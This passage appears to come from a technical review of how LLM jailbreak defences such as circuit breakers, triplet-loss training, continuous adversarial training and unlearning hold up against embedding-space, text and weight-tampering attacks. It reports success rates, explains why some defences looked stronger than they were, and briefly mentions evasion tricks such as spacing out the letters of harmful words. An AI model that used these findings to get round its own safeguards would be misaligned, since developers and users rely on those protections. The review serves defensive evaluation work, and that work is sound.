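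Another group broke the defence with one universal set of vectors instead of searching separately for each request. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports that this set succeeded on 95% of test requests. The researchers suggest that the vectors may keep the model's internal state from looking harmful, so the disruption never starts. If so, the defence fails because Zou and colleagues assumed that every attack leads to the same internal state. Their training covered the states that harmful text produces, but free vectors can apparently produce the same answers through other states.

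Schwinn and Geisler also got 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier Mistral, none of which had circuit breakers. This is a good sign for the attack, but it means the score can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack any harder. The results with one answer suggest they did. The improved attack got 57.2% and 51.7% on the protected models, well below what the weaker original attack had achieved on the undefended ones.

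The original claim of strong resistance to embedding-space attacks was therefore wrong, although the defence probably still makes answers harder to get and worse. The circuit-breaker paper came out a month before the re-evaluation, so it doesn't respond to it. It does call the attack unrealistically strong, but that doesn't hold for the two tested models, since both have public weights.

### Text attacks on circuit breakers

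The re-evaluation is weak evidence about text attacks, and circuit breakers still look useful against them. Simko and colleagues tried two such attacks on Llama 3 8B. GCG's success rate was 31% on the undefended model and 3% with circuit breakers. For a stronger version of GCG, which optimises for harmful answers instead of a fixed opening, the rate fell from 52.5% to 13.75%. These figures come from the lenient HarmBench judge. By StrongREJECT, the stronger attack succeeded on only 3.75% of requests. Simko and colleagues report that its successful answers often began to stutter later on.

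Schwinn and Geisler mention early reports that people had got past circuit breakers by hand, for example by putting spaces between the letters of harmful words. They give no success rates, so it's hard to say how serious this is.

Adaptive text attacks have lowered the reported robustness of other defences. JBShield, for example, checks the model's internal state for signs of a jailbreak, and its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a text attack designed to avoid those signs, which succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. The low success rates of text attacks on circuit breakers could rise in the same way.

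### Six settings, six different results

Simko and colleagues were testing circuit breakers because they had a rival defence to propose. It also changes the model's internal vectors, but it uses a triplet loss, which compares distances:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big)$$

Here $a$ is a vector in the new model, $p$ is a vector it should be close to, $n$ is one it should be far from, and $m$ is a margin. If $a$ is 2 units from $p$ and 5 from $n$, and the margin is 4, the loss is 1, so training continues to move $a$ toward $p$ and away from $n$. For harmful text, $p$ is the average of the new model's harmful vectors and $n$ is the original model's vector. Training therefore gathers the harmful vectors in one place, far from their original positions. A second term of the same form keeps harmless vectors near their original positions and away from the harmful ones.

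The strongest version of the defence adds adversarial training. A small added module learns to push the model's internal state towards harmful answers, and the defence trains the model on the resulting states.

Simko and colleagues tried each of the six attack settings on 41 harmful requests. The settings differed in starting sentence, stopping point and step size, which varied by a factor of 1,000. The table gives the success rates on Llama 3 8B, as measured by StrongREJECT. In its last two columns, a request counts as a success if any of the six settings succeeded on it. RepBend is another defence that changes internal vectors.

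| Defence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Any of six | Any of six, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 27% | 68% | 71% | 24% | 73% | 90% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 0% | 29% | 90% |
| RepBend | 2% | 10% | 20% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 39% | 73% |
| Triplet | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 66% |
| Triplet with adversarial training | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 76% |

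The ranking of the defences depends on the attack setting. With setting 1, RepBend looks much better than circuit breakers, and with setting 3 it looks much worse. Setting 6 is the most effective against the undefended model and the least effective against circuit breakers. A tester who tuned the attack on the undefended model and then used only the best setting would have reported 0% for circuit breakers.

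*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) found a similar effect with a pool of nine attacks on Google's Gemma models. When the researchers chose the attack that was strongest without the defence, turning on the defence cut the risk score on Gemma 3 from 0.97 to 0.57. When they chose the attack that worked best against the defence, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.87. A tester therefore has to choose the attack while the defence is on.

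Simko and colleagues report a worst attack success rate of 2% against their defence across the six settings, or one request in 41. This seems to be a mistake, because their detailed results show 5% for setting 1, or two requests, which also matches their figure for all six settings together. The difference is only one request, but the sample is small. With two successes in 41, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

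Even 5% is suspiciously low. The attack seems reasonably strong, because the six settings together broke 90% of requests on the undefended model. But the HarmBench judge counted 76% of requests as broken on the defended model. If Simko and colleagues are right about that judge, the vectors usually made the model begin by agreeing, but the answer then stopped making sense.

This could mean that the defence works as intended, since a garbled answer is useless to an attacker. It could also mean that the attack stopped too early, because each run ended once the loss on the opening was low enough, whether or not a coherent answer followed. By Tramèr and colleagues' standard, the loss may no longer be a good proxy for success on this model. A fairer test would use an objective that depends on the whole answer, or at least judge answers from several points in each run, as Schwinn and Geisler did.

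Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings and more attempts might raise the attack's success rate. Their results on Mistral 7B are also less impressive. Over the six settings, the attack broke 34% of requests with the triplet defence (without adversarial training) and 41% with circuit breakers, as scored by StrongREJECT. The triplet defence did worse when scored by the HarmBench judge, with 98% of requests broken compared with 85% for circuit breakers.

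No outside group seems to have published a retest of the triplet defence. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues expected a lack of independent retests to become common, because large models take a lot of computation to run and attacking them takes a lot of work. These obstacles are smaller for embedding-space attacks, which need far less computation than text attacks. Schwinn and Geisler could retest circuit breakers with little effort because the developers had released their code and models, and Simko and colleagues have released their code too.

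### What to ask about a reported number

For a claim that a model resists embedding-space attacks, these questions cover most of what has gone wrong so far:

- **How many steps did the attack run?** Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, depending on how long the attack took to stop improving. If the success rate is still rising at the last step, the reported figure is too low. Zou and colleagues' description of their embedding-space attack gives no number of steps.
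- **How many restarts and settings did the testers try?** They should report the result for each setting and for all of them together, and they should choose the settings on the defended model.
- **Did they limit the size of the vectors?** A model can genuinely resist small changes, so a low success rate under a tight limit isn't suspicious in itself. The rate should rise as the limit does and approach 100% without one, provided the capability is there.
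- **What did the loss do?** If it stayed high, the optimiser failed, and the result says little about the defence. If it fell and the answers were still bad, the loss was probably measuring the wrong thing. The rows of x's are an example, since the model had already produced the target opening.
- **How many answers per request did they judge?** Two defences are comparable only with the same number of attempts.
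- **Who judged the answers?** Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues cite studies in which judge models were often only slightly better than guessing. Two judges differed by 61 percentage points on circuit breakers, so testers should use more than one and read a sample themselves, especially the answers that decide whether a request counts as broken.
- **What happens without the attack, and without the defence?** The undefended Mistral complied with 57.8% of harmful requests when Zou and colleagues simply asked. That is almost exactly what Schwinn and Geisler's improved attack got from the protected version with one answer per request. The same percentage on Llama 3, which complied with only 12.4% when asked, would mean something quite different.

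Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these problems with a simpler test. A developer trains a model to hide a key and reveal it only after a secret input. The attack must then make the model reveal the key. The tester knows that the model contains the key and that at least one input reveals it, so the attack can fail only because its search was inadequate. The tester can check the answer by comparing text, without a judge. To rule out answer-forcing, the attack's target must not include the key.

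The position paper also gives the main objection to such tests: real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, so progress on a simple puzzle may not carry over. This matters less for embedding-space attacks on downloaded weights, because the attacker can leave the filters out. A bigger problem is that hiding one key may be much easier or harder to undo than a defence covering thousands of harmful subjects. Recovering the key shows that the optimiser works, but the tester still has to adapt the attack to the real defence.

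## Whether robustness to vectors carries over to text

Robustness to vectors is certain to carry over to typed jailbreaks in one case. A model that resisted all possible sequences of 20 vectors would also resist every suffix of 20 tokens, because tokens enter the model as vectors.

Nobody can show that a current language model resists every vector attack. Developers have shown only weaker properties, such as resistance to small changes in the model's vectors or to one particular vector attack. Neither property logically implies that the model resists text attacks, so researchers have had to test this by experiment.

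### Training against small changes to the vectors

Continuous adversarial training means training a model to behave safely while its input vectors are under attack. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied it to five open chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their main method, CAT, repeats these steps:

1. It takes a harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $\hat{y}$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
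2. It attacks the request's embeddings for ten steps, using signed gradients to make $\hat{y}$ more likely. No vector may move further than $\epsilon$ from its token's embedding. Depending on the model, $\epsilon$ is between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding.
3. It holds the resulting change $\delta$ fixed and updates the model so that, on the attacked input, $y$ becomes more likely and $\hat{y}$ less likely.
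4. In the same update, it trains the model on ordinary conversations without an attack, using seven of these for every harmful request.

In symbols, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

$$\text{with} \quad \delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)$$

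where $f_\theta$ gives the model's probability for an answer, and $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and its answer. The first term pulls the model towards the safe answer, the second pushes it away from the harmful one, and the third preserves its usefulness.

The second term needs a limit because a model can keep making an improbable answer less probable forever. In early runs this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore changed the term so that it has almost no effect once the answer's log-probability falls below a cut-off, which was −5 in most runs (a probability of about 0.7%).

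A second method, CAPO, does without the ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, $f_{\theta_0}$, which sees the request without the attack:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y} \mid x)}$$

Training minimises $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so with $\beta = 0.25$ the target for $h$ is 2. At that target, the attacked model should favour the safe answer over the harmful one about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as strongly as the original did without an attack. Exceeding the target raises the loss, which keeps the model closer to the original.

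### The saving over token-level training

Mazeika and colleagues had already trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, the token-level search. Training R2D2 takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to update one attack, while CAT and CAPO, which use vector attacks, take ten of each. R2D2 therefore uses 128.5 times as many passes in total per update.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAPO used at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over the whole of training, 553,000 compared with 165.6 million. CAT used 234,000, about 708 times fewer than R2D2. Some of the saving comes from doing less training, since R2D2's training included 64,000 attack updates and CAPO's about 23,000. The 128.5 figure is therefore the better measure of how much computation vectors save.

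### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests and, in the last column, the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
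| Gemma 2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
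| | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

(The paper's results table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text describes it as CAT. The 99% must also be a slip, since 40 requests can't produce it.)

GCG became much less effective on all five models, although the attacks used in training never changed a token. The vector attack seems to have caused this drop. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO training without it, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3. Training with a weaker attack, of one step instead of ten, lowered the rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the full version.

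The results against PAIR are mixed. CAT made no difference on Phi-3 and little on Mistral. PAIR can rewrite the whole request, while GCG only adds a suffix, so PAIR's prompts may be further from anything the training covered. R2D2, which was trained on GCG's token attacks, resisted GCG completely, but PAIR still succeeded on 60% of requests according to the paper's results table, or 40% according to its text. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against the Zephyr version trained with CAT.

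With 40 requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The attacks were also standard ones, not redesigned for these models. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried an attack that Andriushchenko and colleagues call adaptive, and its success rate on Phi-3 fell from 100% to 0%. But they ran it with its published commands, and an attacker who knew about the defence would change the attack.

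A larger replication supports the main finding. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied CAT to six models and tested each against six text attacks, using 100 harmful requests and five attempts per jailbreak. CAT lowered the average success rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack. On Vicuna 7B, for instance, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6% and PAIR's from 64.4% to 7.8%.

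In these experiments, CAT made Mistral and Vicuna much worse at answering ordinary requests. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Mistral won 91% of these comparisons before CAT and 16% after, while Vicuna's win rate fell from 77% to 37%. A model that answers ordinary requests badly will probably answer harmful ones badly too, so part of the attacks' lower success rate may come from damage to the model. The Qwen2.5 result is more encouraging, because the model still won 77% of the comparisons (down from 91%) while GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%.

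### Refusing the wrong requests

The harmless requests in the table have the same grammar as the harmful ones in HarmBench, which are mostly commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Polite phrasing also got harmful requests answered. R2D2, and to some extent the new models, had learned to refuse a style of sentence because the harmful examples in training shared it.

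Common tests of usefulness miss this problem because a model may refuse only when its input has the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. Testers normally run MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, without that formatting. When Xhonneux and colleagues added it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions.

They conclude that their own models refuse far less, which is true on the 40 harmless requests for all of them except Phi-3 with CAT. But Zephyr with CAT, which answered nearly all of those requests, refused 217 of the exam questions, about 70% as many as R2D2. Forty short commands are too few to reveal every kind of question that a model has learned to refuse.

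### Safe nearby, vulnerable further away

All the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained failed when the attack could change the embeddings by any amount. They ran this attack to check that masked gradients weren't causing the good results. The failures don't contradict those results, because training only covered changes up to $\epsilon$.

The toy model with two-dimensional embeddings shows how both can be true. It complies when the score $3x + 4y - 6$ is positive, and the highest-scoring token, (0, 1), scores −2. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so moving a vector by a distance $r$ raises the score by at most $5r$. An attack that starts from this token must therefore move its vector by more than 0.4 to make the model comply.

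Suppose adversarial training changes the score to $3x + 4y - 9$. The token now scores −5, and an attack has to move its vector by more than 1 to succeed. Unlike the old model, the new one withstands every change of size 0.5, but an unlimited attack still breaks it.

The bound is also why robustness to text is not guaranteed. The other tokens in the toy model are at least 1.41 away from (0, 1), so a bound of 0.5 excludes all of them. Real tokens are probably also further apart than 5% of an embedding's length. If so, training never includes the vectors of a text jailbreak, and the model's robustness to small changes in vectors has to generalise to text with replaced or added words.

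In the toy model this works because the new threshold lowers the score of every input by 3. A large network could learn something similar, such as refusing even when a request looks only slightly harmful. It could also learn a correction that applies only near the requests it trained on. The results for PAIR on Mistral suggest that some of what the model learns is local in this way.

A model that is safe only against embedding perturbations below a certain size can still be an improvement for a company that offers a text-only service, if the effect carries over to typed attacks. But someone who downloads the weights can use larger perturbations.

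### A theory of why it carries over

Fu and Wang tried to explain the effect mathematically using a much simpler model, a transformer with linear attention. Its input is $N$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ paired with a number $y_i$ that depends linearly on it, followed by a new vector whose number the model has to predict. The embedding step multiplies each $x_i$ by a matrix $W$.

During training, an attacker may shift each embedded example $W x_i$ by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ original vectors by up to $\rho$, before the embedding step. This stands for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the prediction error in the test is at most

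$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W$, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller. They say this "clearly explains" why training on vectors protects against text jailbreaks.

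That claim is too strong because the result only bounds the error from above, and a falling bound doesn't prove that the error itself falls. The effect can also be tiny. If the smallest singular value is 1, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the fraction by only 0.01%, as long as $W$ stays the same. More importantly, the theory's original inputs are continuous vectors that shift a little, while a text attacker replaces entire tokens. The theory makes it plausible that robustness can pass through an embedding step, but it doesn't account for the gaps between tokens.

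Fu and Wang used the bound to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty $\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar{\sigma})^2$ to keep the singular values close to their average $\bar\sigma$. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell to 15.6%, from 23.6% with CAT, with almost no change in usefulness. With ER-CAT, Vicuna won 65% of the comparisons, up from 37% with CAT, but was somewhat less robust. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT reduced the share of comparisons won from 46% to 30% without consistently improving robustness.

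It isn't clear that the penalty caused the improvements, because ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1, while CAT used 0.5. The smaller weight alone could explain why Vicuna stayed more useful. Fu and Wang varied the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no clear trend in usefulness or robustness. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty would distinguish the two explanations.

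### Latent attacks, mixed attacks and hard examples

Latent adversarial training attacks the vectors between two layers instead of the embeddings. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write it for a text classifier as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{H}} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x; \tilde{H}), y\big)\Big]$$

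where $\ell$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label, and $\tilde{H}$ replaces the internal vectors after one chosen layer, staying within a set distance of the original ones. One possible advantage is that different wordings of a request may lead to similar internal vectors. A small change at that point could then stand for a larger change in the text.

With eight steps, the attack still accounts for about two-thirds of the training computation. He et al. reduced the total by 29.6% on average, partly by computing the attack on a pruned copy of the model, but lost some robustness.

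MixAT, a 2025 method by Dékány and colleagues, trains on text attacks and vector attacks together. The text attacks include reworded requests, so the vector changes can start from these as well as from the original wording. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, tested the published MixAT models with direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr, the attacks' average success rate was 1.25% against MixAT and 5% against a published CAT model.

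On Llama 3 8B the order was reversed, with 3.1% for MixAT and 1.25% for CAT. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT with the public code, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 was 22.5%, compared with 2.5% for the published CAT model and 12.5% for MixAT. Retraining CAT changed the result more than switching to MixAT did, and with 40 requests per test it is hard to say which method is better.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, WARDEN, changes how training combines the losses from different requests. The methods above use a plain average, so a few requests that the attack breaks easily can get lost among many that it doesn't. WARDEN minimises

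$$\lambda r + \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big), \qquad \tau = \lambda + \kappa$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on request $i$ under attack, $r$ limits how uneven the weights may become, $\kappa$ is a small constant for stability, and training adjusts $\lambda$. In effect, each request gets a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. With losses of 1, 1 and 4 and $\tau = 10$, the hardest request gets 40% of the weight. With $\tau = 1$, it gets 91%.

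This can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing the attack. Adding it to CAPO gave the largest gains, lowering the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr.

On Zephyr, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so much of the improvement may come from refusing in general. On Mistral, the share only fell from 97.5% to 95%, which makes that result more convincing. Zhang and colleagues describe over-refusal as an occasional problem. They mention a version of Llama 3 that had a 0% attack success rate but answered only 65% of harmless requests, but they don't mention the worse case on Zephyr. They also point out that giving hard examples more weight doesn't ensure robustness to attacks unlike those in training.

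### Predicting text attacks from vector attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using vector attacks to estimate how vulnerable a model is to text attacks, rather than to train it. They base this on a correlation of 0.99, across several versions of Gemma, between the loss under a vector attack and the loss under GCG, a text attack. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of four models, all trained with the same method, so the correlation is little evidence on its own.

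Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight unlearning methods to remove weapons-relevant biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B, and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They attacked every model in 11 ways and measured how much its score rose on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test.

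Five of the attacks used text, including GCG, AutoPrompt and PAIR. The other six changed the model's embeddings, internal vectors or weights. All eleven were universal, to guard against answer-forcing.

Che and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a table of numbers, to a table with a row for each of 65 models and a column for each of 11 attacks. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation, compared with about 27% if the attacks had nothing in common and varied equally. In a talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper described this as a sign that the attacks exploit models in related ways.

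The shared variation may also arise because the saved versions differ in how much knowledge they have lost. A version saved early in unlearning has lost little, so no attack can restore much, while every attack has more to restore in a later version. This alone would make attacks look related. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with successful unlearning, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

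Across the 65 models, the success of the embedding attack correlated positively with that of the best text attack. Che and colleagues report a p-value near zero, but they don't treat it as a formal test because the models aren't independent. The correlations between text attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, and text attacks generally predicted one another's success better than tampering attacks did.

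A harder test used an attack that only the authors affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute knew about. Most correlations became weak, including the one for embedding attacks. Only pruning (deleting the least important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text still predicted the result clearly. In a separate experiment, the success of tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio didn't strongly predict the models' results on a different set of biology questions. Che and colleagues conclude that tampering attacks can be informative about new attacks, but not necessarily about new tasks.

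Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under text attacks from its results under four other attacks. Using tampering attacks as well as text attacks for the prediction raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. The set of three attacks with the smallest prediction error was PAIR, the embedding attack and BEAST, a token search that doesn't use gradients. However, the next four sets were almost as accurate, and only one of them included the embedding attack.

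The evidence on refusals is weaker. Che and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. The success of tampering attacks did not clearly correlate with that of the five text attacks, but it did correlate well with that of Cascade, a commercial attack that uses several rounds of conversation. Nine models are too few to tell which of these results would replicate.

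### How a stronger attack can lose

The original Llama 3 8B chat model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly without an attack. The best text attack raised this to 75%, and the best of the six tampering attacks to only 71%. On the unlearned models, tampering attacks raised accuracy more than text attacks did. The table gives results for some of these models, using the best version for each method. RMU makes the internal vectors noisy on dangerous topics, and TAR is meant to survive fine-tuning.

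| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The original model had no suppressed knowledge to recover. The text attacks presumably helped it use what it already knew on a multiple-choice test, while most tampering either damaged it or had little to undo. (Latent adversarial training doesn't seem to have made RMU harder to reverse, and TAR's resistance is less impressive because the model often struggled to write fluently.)

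An embedding attack can do worse than a text attack if the changes it can make are limited. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so an attacker free to choose any vectors could do at least as well as one limited to text. But Che and colleagues limited the size of the change and changed only the embeddings of a fixed introduction to the questions. In the toy model, an attacker who starts at the worst token, (−1, 0), and can change its embedding by at most 0.5 can raise the score from −9 to at most −6.5. Replacing the token with (0, 1) raises it to −2.

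Even without a bound, the optimiser still has to find good vectors, and those vectors have to work on new questions. The argument covers only the loss on the requests used in the search. Results on new questions can differ, as Schwinn and colleagues found when they attacked Vicuna with universal vectors of unlimited size. Allowing more vectors should have made the attack at least as strong, but its success rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2%.

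A tester therefore can't treat the result of an embedding attack as an upper limit on what text attacks can achieve. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning came closer to such a limit. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and at least as well as the UK institute's attack on 60. A single training step on 64 harmless biology texts was enough to raise the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

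*TamperBench* (2026) covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. It also found that a form of fine-tuning, called jailbreak-tuning, was usually the most damaging. It ranks a defence named Triplet, apparently the one by Simko and colleagues, among the best of those applied during safety training, which is some outside support for that method.

However, fine-tuning can overstate the danger from text attacks. On the model with circuit breakers, the best tampering attack raised the score by 40 points and the best text attack raised it by 2. A company that offers only a text service could tell from the tampering result that the knowledge is still in the model, but not whether any customer could extract it.
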